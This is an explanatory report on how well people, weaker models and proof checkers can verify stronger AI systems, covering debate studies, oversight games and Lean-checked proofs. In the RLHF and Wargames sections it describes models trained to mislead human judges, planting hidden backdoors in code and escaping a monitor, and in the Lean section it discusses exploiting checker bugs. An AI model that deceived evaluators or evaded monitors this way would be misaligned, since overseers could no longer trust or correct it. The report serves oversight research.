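The improvement in the newest study is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but the resulting accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Carro and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a different question on the same topic. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, which also wasn't significantly better than chance.

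Several differences between the experiments could explain why Carro and colleagues found accuracy near 58% when Khan and colleagues had found 88%. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice and had passed a selection stage, while Carro and colleagues used newcomers who saw one debate each. The questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differed. The lack of confirmed quotations may have mattered most, since a judge who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can't tell a true date from an invented one. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2026 experiment with sources that software confirms. If accuracy stayed near 58%, missing evidence wouldn't be the explanation, and the case for debate on open questions would be much weaker.

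Several judges did better than one, though each verdict then takes several people's time. When Carro and colleagues combined verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion was a worse use of the judges' time. Among groups who had read a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after they discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes.

Another way to lower the error rate is to keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. In the debate and group discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall after the debate. Accuracy was 75.0% among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer using this rule would need about 3.6 judgements for each one it kept, a quarter of the kept verdicts would still be wrong, and the outputs that left people unsure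 would remain unjudged. The same approach worked much better in the story experiments, where Khan and colleagues could keep 65% of verdicts at 94% accuracy.

### Training that makes checking harder or easier

In most of these experiments, the policy hadn't learned from the evaluators' verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of such learning by training one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. The question-answering model's rewards came from models fitted to human judgements. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

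People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the passage questions and had three minutes per answer, while 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs and had ten minutes per program. The table gives the miss rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

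| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so by that measure the capability gap stayed about the same. But people would have had to do more work checking the outputs to keep their miss rate from rising. A forecast of this work based only on capability would leave out that increase.

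The judges tried as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions both times, and their average time per program rose from 540 seconds to 558. But the outputs had changed in ways that made the judges' usual checks less effective. Wrong programs now passed all the tests people wrote for them, contained fewer of the common slips that people look for first, and were harder to read. Wrong answers about the passages came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem.

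Tight time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes to read, and the judges had only three minutes. With enough time to read everything, they might have caught most of the false quotations. But this would take five times as long per answer, which might be impractical for a developer who needs many thousands of judgements.

Training can also make outputs easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions hard for people to evaluate under time pressure. They then trained it against a smaller model, the verifier, in alternating rounds:

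- The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct.
- The larger model wrote solutions in one of two roles. As a helpful author it earned a reward for being correct, and as a sneaky author for being wrong. In both roles it earned more if the verifier found the solution convincing.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. The solutions were less accurate than they would have been with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

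A more legible policy can be worth using even if it is less accurate. Suppose one policy is right 95% of the time and each solution takes 10 minutes to check, while a more legible one is right 85% of the time and each solution takes 3 minutes. If the checks are reliable, getting 100 correct solutions takes about 17.5 hours of checking with the first policy and about 6 with the second. The legible policy would be a bad choice only if it failed on the problems that people most needed solved.

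However, the training that made honest solutions clearer also made the sneaky ones harder for people to judge. The method therefore makes solutions easier to verify if the policy's objective is to be clear, but could make them harder to verify if its objective is to mislead. It also needed problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers to later work.

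### How far a judge's conviction can be trusted

A judge's verdict depends on what the judge believes, and AI systems have become very good at changing beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

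The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The difference shrank but didn't disappear when debaters were coached with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral chat, by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

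The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

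People could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot, so a judge who feels well informed after such a conversation may have learned things that aren't true.

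Checking the claims would take much longer than hearing them. At four minutes per claim, the 37 claims in a typical conversation would take about two and a half hours to check, and the 12 in a restricted one about 48 minutes. Limiting how much a model may write is a simple way to reduce this time, and the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues both set word limits. A developer who removed such limits to let debaters give fuller arguments might get less reliable verdicts.

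This study tests evaluation only indirectly, because the proposals had no correct answer and people had come to talk, not to find errors. They also heard from only one side, as in a consultancy. In the debate experiments, judges heard two sides and were asked for the true answer. Their confidence was informative, though Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 90% sure tended to be overconfident. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are therefore mainly evidence against relying on a person's conviction when that person has heard only from the policy. A test of debate would put equally persuasive systems on both sides of factual questions and measure whether judges still favoured the true answer as the systems improved.

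AI's influence on people's attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again 5 to 10 months later. Waiting before giving a verdict might therefore help, but the delay would add to the cost of verification, and judges may forget true arguments along with false ones.

### Fixed time limits and known answers

Most of these experiments set a time limit, or let people stop when they felt finished, and then measured accuracy rather than the time needed to reach a given accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that the miss rate on passage questions rose from 41% to 65% with a three-minute limit. Getting it back to 41% might take five minutes, an hour or an expert, and each would imply a very different growth in verification cost. Michael and colleagues came closest to measuring the trade-off between effort and accuracy by penalizing judges for extra rounds,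 but they tested only one penalty size.

Measuring it properly would require a lot of labour. Researchers need about 290 judgements of flawed outputs in each condition to have a good chance of telling a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%. Testing three policies of increasing capability under four time limits would therefore require about 3,500 judgements. At 50 minutes each, the average for the code reviews, these would take about 2,900 hours, and measuring false alarms would add more time for judging sound outputs. Khan and colleagues spent over a thousand hours on questions that each took a fraction of 50 minutes, so an experiment of this size is feasible for a large laboratory, though not for most academic groups.

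Someone also had to know the right answers to score the judges. The person who planted a bug knew where it was, and other readers had seen the whole story. The experiments therefore measure how well one person checks what another already knows, and the capability gap never exceeds what people can establish with enough time. It would be a mistake to extend the results in a straight line to policies whose work no person can fully judge.

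Planting flaws in such work would solve part of the problem, since researchers would know about those flaws even if they couldn't tell whether the rest was correct. But planted flaws may not resemble the ones the policy produces. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than bugs that reviewers had caught in ordinary use. The latter are also a biased sample, because they exclude bugs that nobody noticed.

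## Experiments in which weaker models oversee stronger ones

An experiment that varies both the policy and the evaluator's effort needs thousands of judgements, which would take people a long time to make. Many researchers therefore use a weak model as the evaluator and a stronger model as the policy. This lets them choose the size of the capability gap, measure it, and repeat each comparison many times. They also know which verdicts are right, because they use tasks with known answers or games with a clear winner.

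In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), an early study, weaker models judged debates between stronger ones on a range of reasoning tasks, and debate brought only limited benefits. Early studies like this one compared few models, so they couldn't show how the results change as the capability gap widens.

### Ratings for capability and for oversight

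Engels and colleagues ran a larger comparison in early 2025 with 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o. They used Elo ratings, which turn a record of wins and losses into one number per player. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the overseen model's rating is *H*, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The odds of winning depend only on the difference between the ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead means odds of about 3 to 1.

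The researchers measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. This scale is imperfect because the votes partly reflect taste. Each model then played several oversight games and got two more ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the model being overseen.

Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating at a game to depend on its general capability in three stages. The rating would be flat while the model was too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line as capability increased, and be flat again once the model played as well as possible. They tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so once a model has found this strategy,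 more general capability doesn't improve its play. The ratings followed the three stages, with some deviations among the weaker models.

If a policy reaches the upper plateau, further gains in its general capability don't make it any harder to oversee in that game.

### Four oversight games

The four main games were simplified versions of oversight problems. In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is right. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, a model adds a hidden malfunction to a short program and the overseer has to flag it. In Wargames, a role-play, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

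| Game | Overseen model's rating as capability rises | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate looks far better than the other games partly because random play almost never wins those. The judges' ratings in Debate rose with capability on three sets of questions but hardly changed on a fourth, BoolQ.

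These success rates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines, because the 14 models span only 274 points on the Arena scale. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest models barely won half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger models did better because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. This improvement stops once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, so the 10.0% figure may be too pessimistic for programs this simple. But real attacks can spread over many files, which would probably make them harder to find.

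### How the task affects the decline

The slopes of the fitted lines show how much a wider gap hurts. Suppose the overseen model's rating in a game rises by *m* points for every point of general capability. If the overseer stays the same and the gap widens by *D* points, the odds against the overseer grow by a factor of

10^(*mD*/400).

When the gap widens by 400 points, the overseer's odds get ten times worse if *m* is 1, about three times worse if *m* is 0.5, and no worse if *m* is 0. If the overseer improves too, so that the gap stays constant, its odds improve if its slope is steeper than the stronger model's and worsen if it is shallower. The same gap can therefore be harmless in one task and ruinous in another, so there is unlikely to be a single answer to whether verification keeps up.

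A low success rate isn't always due to the capability gap. In Wargames, the overseen model's rating stayed mostly flat as its general capability increased, so a weak monitor would probably have done almost as badly against a model of its own level. The success rate there would improve with a better monitor but not with a weaker overseen model.

These results don't show how much effort verification takes, because the overseer's effort was fixed. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer judged each program five times and the majority judgment was used. As with people given a single time limit, a low success rate doesn't show whether more attempts would help at all. They would help if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, since 22 attempts would then catch it 90% of the time.

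The game also leaves out false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would never lose.

### Nested oversight

One proposal for handling a wide capability gap is to cross it in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

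The calculation is simple if both ratings rise one for one with general capability. Let *D* be the total gap, *n* the number of equal steps, and *L* the overseer's lead when it faces a model of its own level. Then

P(all steps succeed) = [1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *L*)/400)]^(−*n*).

The table applies this formula to a gap of 400 points.

| Steps | No lead at equal capability | 400-point lead | 800-point lead |
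|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

Splitting the capability gap into smaller steps makes each contest easier for the overseer but adds more chances to fail. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. If the game does favor the overseer, using a few steps helps, and it helps more when the gap is larger. With an 800-point gap and an 800-point advantage for the overseer, the success rate rises from 50% with one step to 88% with five.

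The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, and they fall further for stronger policies. They also assume that the steps are independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be false. If an early overseer wrongly approves a model, that model then judges its successor, and its approval is weak evidence that the successor can be trusted.

### How stronger policies change the errors

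Most of the games pit a model against its overseer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, instead studied ordinary mistakes. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and had each model check the answers of all 15. The checkers saw a full solution but not the correct answer.

How often a checker missed a wrong answer depended mainly on which model had written it. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the difference can't be explained by the stronger model failing on harder problems. Strong models made arithmetic slips and contradicted themselves less often than weak ones, and their wrong solutions tended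 to be consistent from beginning to end.

If repeated checks were independent, cutting the miss rate to about 10% would take 2 checks of the weak model's answer and 12 of the strong one's. This sixfold increase in work is probably an underestimate, since a model that overlooks an error once will often overlook it again. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of sound answers, and a single rejection discards an answer, 12 independent checks would discard 31% of the sound ones.

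The false-alarm rate depended more on how hard the problem was. Checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were checking, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. On those problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms involved this kind of mistake. If a more capable policy takes on harder problems, checkers may therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes because they are subtler, and reject a larger share of its correct solutions because they can't solve the problems themselves.

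Using a stronger checker had limited benefit. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at checking answers. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which checkers accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model producing the answers was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters, because both missed so many errors.

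### More computing for the checker

Zhou and colleagues also tested two checkers that write out much longer reasoning before giving a verdict. Unlike the ordinary checkers, these got better at finding errors as the problems became easier. But they still missed more errors as the policy got stronger. Because the comparison covers only two kinds of checker, it doesn't show how much extra reasoning would offset a given improvement in the policy.

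*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to providing a cost curve. Its method, Weaver, combines 33 imperfect checkers. A model writes 100 answers to each question, every checker scores every answer, and Weaver picks the answer most likely to be right, giving more weight to the more accurate checkers. It estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree with each other, so it needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

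Across four sets of questions, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time. Choosing the most common of 100 answers to each question raised this to 72.2%, and choosing with Weaver raised it to 87.7%. A perfect checker would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions all 100 answers were wrong.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues plotted accuracy against the computing used for each question, measured in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). Accuracy stopped rising at between 4 and 8 exaFLOPs when they took the most common answer, but with Weaver, which uses a variety of checkers, it kept rising up to 512 exaFLOPs, at least 64 times as much computing. Adding checkers had diminishing returns, though, because they tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

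This curve includes the computing used to write the answers as well as to check them, so it doesn't show how much checking alone takes. Choosing the best of 100 answers is also easier than judging one answer, since a checker can be wrong about many of them and still rank a correct one first. On a very hard set of competition problems, where few of the answers were right, Weaver had trouble finding the right ones. The checkers, which had up to 72 billion parameters, also weren't weaker than the policy, which had 70 billion, so the experiment shows what many imperfect checkers can do when the capability gap is small.

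The researchers also trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper gives the saving in computing as 97.3% in one place and 99.97% in another, but even at the lower figure, checking would take very little computing. However, the researchers tested the small model on the same kind of questions and answers they trained it on. A developer might have to run all 33 checkers again to retrain it for each new policy, and that computing should count as part of verification too.

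### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Combining checkers works best when they miss different flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.2, both will miss about 7%, and with a correlation of 0.77, about 16%. At 0.77, the second checker doubles the computing but catches only a fifth of the flaws that the first one missed. Forecasting isn't the same as looking for flaws, so the correlation may be lower in verification.

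The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors were more alike if both models were accurate, or if they shared a developer or underlying design. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models and also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they compared only models from different developers.

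Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and the probability they assign to each.

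Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

The miss rate may therefore rise even if the checker remains as capable as the policy. If the two become more alike as they improve, the checker would make more and more of the policy's remaining mistakes itself. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

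### Where weak models differ from people

These experiments are evidence about human oversight only if weak models fail in roughly the way people do. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people and models the same kind of checking work. Two evaluators answer an exam question, two others criticise the pair of answers, and another judges the critiques. The critics and the judge also answer the question themselves.

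People improved as they moved up the levels. On school mathematics questions, 32 graduates were right 66% of the time when they answered alone, 83% when they criticised two answers, and 91% when they judged two critiques. Judging the critiques took about 15 minutes, roughly as long as answering the question, but it relied on four earlier pieces of work. A vote among five people answering separately, which takes about the same total effort, was right 82% of the time. Across five kinds of exam question, judging critiques beat a vote of equal effort by 1.6 to 8.8 points. Working in levels therefore saved some effort, though very little on some tasks.

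Models mostly failed to improve in this way. In one test on difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B saw two answers and had to give its own. It answered correctly 56% of the time when one of them was right, but only 1% of the time when both were wrong. Carro and colleagues also found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker models. An oversight method that fails with a weak model as the judge might therefore still work with a person.

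In the experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, people also judged work by a model that was better than they were. On an advanced English exam, they scored 34% alone and Qwen2.5-72B scored 66%. They scored 67% after reading the model's answers and 72% after reading its critiques of critiques. But there were only 64 questions, so 67% is one question better than the model's score. The people clearly caught up with the model, but the experiment is too small to show that they could correct it.

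In other respects, weak models make oversight look easier than it would be for people. A model can read a long report in seconds, so an experiment with model judges doesn't measure the hours a person would need. A small language model may also have been trained on much the same text as the policy, which could help it follow reasoning that a person would find unfamiliar. Conversely, a person who lacks knowledge can consult a colleague, run an experiment or spend a month learning the subject, while the weak models in these studies gave their verdicts immediately.

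Researchers could measure how much these differences matter by comparing people with weak models that solve the same share of a set of problems unaided. Both groups would check answers from several increasingly capable models, under several limits on time or compute. If the two groups' miss rates rose together, developers could use weak models to predict how much more human effort it will take to check the next model. Otherwise, the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured for language models would not clearly apply to the hours a person needs.

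## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

People and weaker models miss flaws partly because they have to follow the reasoning they are judging. A proof checker doesn't have to, because it is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. It works the same way whether the proof came from a student or from a system far more capable than any mathematician. In November 2026, volunteers used proof checkers to establish within about a day that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, although nobody understood it. Three months earlier, another machine-checked result had set off a dispute that was still unresolved after four weeks. Checking the steps took little effort in both cases, but in the earlier one it was much harder to tell what the computer had proved.

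### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2015, about a decade after he began building automated reasoning tools at Microsoft, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

A Lean file contains statements and their proofs. One statement might be that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof might rewrite the expression as (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where neither factor is negative. The author writes this proof as a few short commands, which a large program called the elaborator turns into a long chain of elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step. If the elaborator or the author makes a mistake in the proof, the kernel rejects it, so users only have to trust the kernel.

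The kernel represents a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of words", and a proof as an object of that type. It checks the proof by confirming that the object has the right type. Ordinary compilers do a simpler version of this check when they reject a program that adds a number to a word.

Every proof rests on assumptions, or axioms. Lean's three standard axioms are that statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same thing. An author can add other axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the file will still compile. But Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, including such gaps, so the list would show if someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it.

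People writing proofs in Lean rarely start from nothing, because they can reuse definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a library that the Lean community maintains. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers divided up a proof of the prime number theorem, which gives the rate at which primes become rarer. A "blueprint" showed every statement the proof needed and how the statements depended on each other, so a software engineer with a few free hours at the weekend could prove one of them. The kernel also checks that the parts fit together, which avoids the usual risk of missing faults that arise between them when work is split up.

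Mathlib's definitions matter as much as its theorems. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a project that developed the theory of the Riemann zeta function, ζ, in Mathlib and included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

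The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The kernel wouldn't have detected an error in a detail like this. People have to judge a statement's faithfulness, which is whether it means what they intended.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to Xataka, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% sure it was right. Hales decided to have a computer check the proof. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, using proof assistants other than Lean.

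Referees spent four years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture without settling whether it was correct. The formal proof settled the question but took more than eleven years, most of which went into writing the argument out in enough detail for a machine to check. Its advantage over ordinary review was a much lower chance of missing an error.

Even this project had trouble with faithfulness. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a detail that another mathematician, Scharf, noticed in 2017. Hales had shown that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most

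π/√18 + *c*/*r*,

where the constant *c* could be different for each packing. The intended statement needs a single *c* that works for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and a kernel will accept a valid proof of either one.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started serious work on it with the company's model Claude on 6 October 2026. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he began by adapting existing methods, found a way to combine several of them on 15 November, and reached a proof of a more general version the next day. That version covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are closely related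 to the zeta function in Riemann's hypothesis.

On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person over twelve working years to read at ten pages an hour. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that his account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". The capability gap was therefore wide enough that the person who directed the work couldn't vouch for it by reading it.

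Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone says a computer has checked: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a fault in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had been running his own checks since the day of the release, and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as they came in. The table combines his results with those from the communities and Head Topics.

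| Check | Result | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Two tools found it identical to Mathlib's | – |
| Compilation | All 175,187 files, no errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC on 20 November |
| Axioms | Only the three standard ones | – |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted every file | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted the full proof | 27 min 42 s |
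| con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof | Accepted the full proof | 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, another separate checker | Accepted every file | – |

Xataka reports that nanoda used 80 threads, so its 28 minutes amounted to at most 37 hours of processor time. lean4lean at first stopped checking five files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps. It had found no mistakes in them, and it accepted them once the limit was raised. Enter.co reports that two slower runs of Lean's own kernel were unfinished on 22 November, although that kernel had already accepted each file separately. Another report said that a rebuild on an isolated machine had reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the proof file exactly.

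Dozens of people compiled the code. Even if fifty people spent ten hours each, the total would be 500 hours, most of it duplicated work. A proof of the same size would have taken about as long to check even if the mathematics had been much easier.

The policy's ability can still matter if it can find a fault in the checker. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that bugs in Lean's kernel were rare until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner hadn't seen a model do this without being told to, but Lean's developers still encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36.

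Independent checkers help because a programming error in one is unlikely to be in the others. They wouldn't help if Lean's logic had a flaw, since they would all apply the same faulty rules. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. The communities also ran their checks on an export of the proof that can't run code, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. All this took work, but people can reuse the checkers for the next proof, so it adds little to the work of each check.

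Understanding the proof is taking longer. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the machine checks without finding an error, and began writing a guide with help from three AI systems. The guide's second draft has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). By 25 November he also listed a check of a shortened version of the Lean proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, will consider an award only after the proof is published, at least two more years pass, and mathematicians generally accept it (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician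 Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

The machine checks are enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, perhaps because another theorem depends on it. But using the proof's ideas on a different problem requires understanding them, and the effort that takes may well grow with the capability gap.

### Ten results and the Connes dispute

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of which had been open for decades. Each came with a Lean proof that had no missing steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also put the theorem statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs.

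In the files Kallel and El Louadi measured, the proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore has to read only about 0.26% of the material. The statement of the most disputed result is 223 lines long, which they describe as an afternoon's reading for the right person.

But the statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI's system had written, even where Mathlib might have had its own. One cryptography result came with 40, including new definitions of a Turing machine and of NP. Readers have to compare each definition with the usual meaning, because a theorem about a slightly different NP might imply nothing about the standard one. OpenAI's records label the files "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system reviewed them, though Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that people may have read the statements without recording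 it.

The dispute concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, which are algebraic structures that describe symmetries. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group if the group has two special properties. OpenAI's model generated a proposed counterexample. Within a day, someone argued in a published critique that the groups in the counterexample lacked one of the properties, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it and signs that a machine had written it. At least two more machine-generated counterexamples came from other laboratories. Some participants asked language models who was right. By 28 August the dispute was still unresolved, and Kallel and El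 Louadi knew of no qualified specialist who had read the 223 lines and published a verdict.

They also say that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the critique can hardly be right about the groups in the Lean proof, because the kernel has checked that they have the property. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the lemmas establishing the property might not apply to the construction OpenAI used, but the kernel rejects any use of a lemma that doesn't apply. The critic could still be right that OpenAI's written description is wrong, or that another definition in the file doesn't capture the intended concept. An expert could settle the second possibility by reading the file's 22 local definitions, without following the proof.

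The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the result is very hard to verify, and better evidence that a checkable format doesn't help much if nobody qualified does the small amount of reading that remains. OpenAI's unit distance result in May came without a Lean proof, but on the day it was announced, five mathematicians published a version they had checked themselves.

### Three layers of checking

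Kallel and El Louadi separate three things that people may mean when they say that someone has verified a proof.

| Layer | Question | Who can answer it | How they expect the cost to behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does each step follow? | A program | Falls towards zero |
| Faithfulness | Does the formal statement mean what people intended? | An expert | Stays about constant per result |
| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The field, over time | Rises as results multiply |

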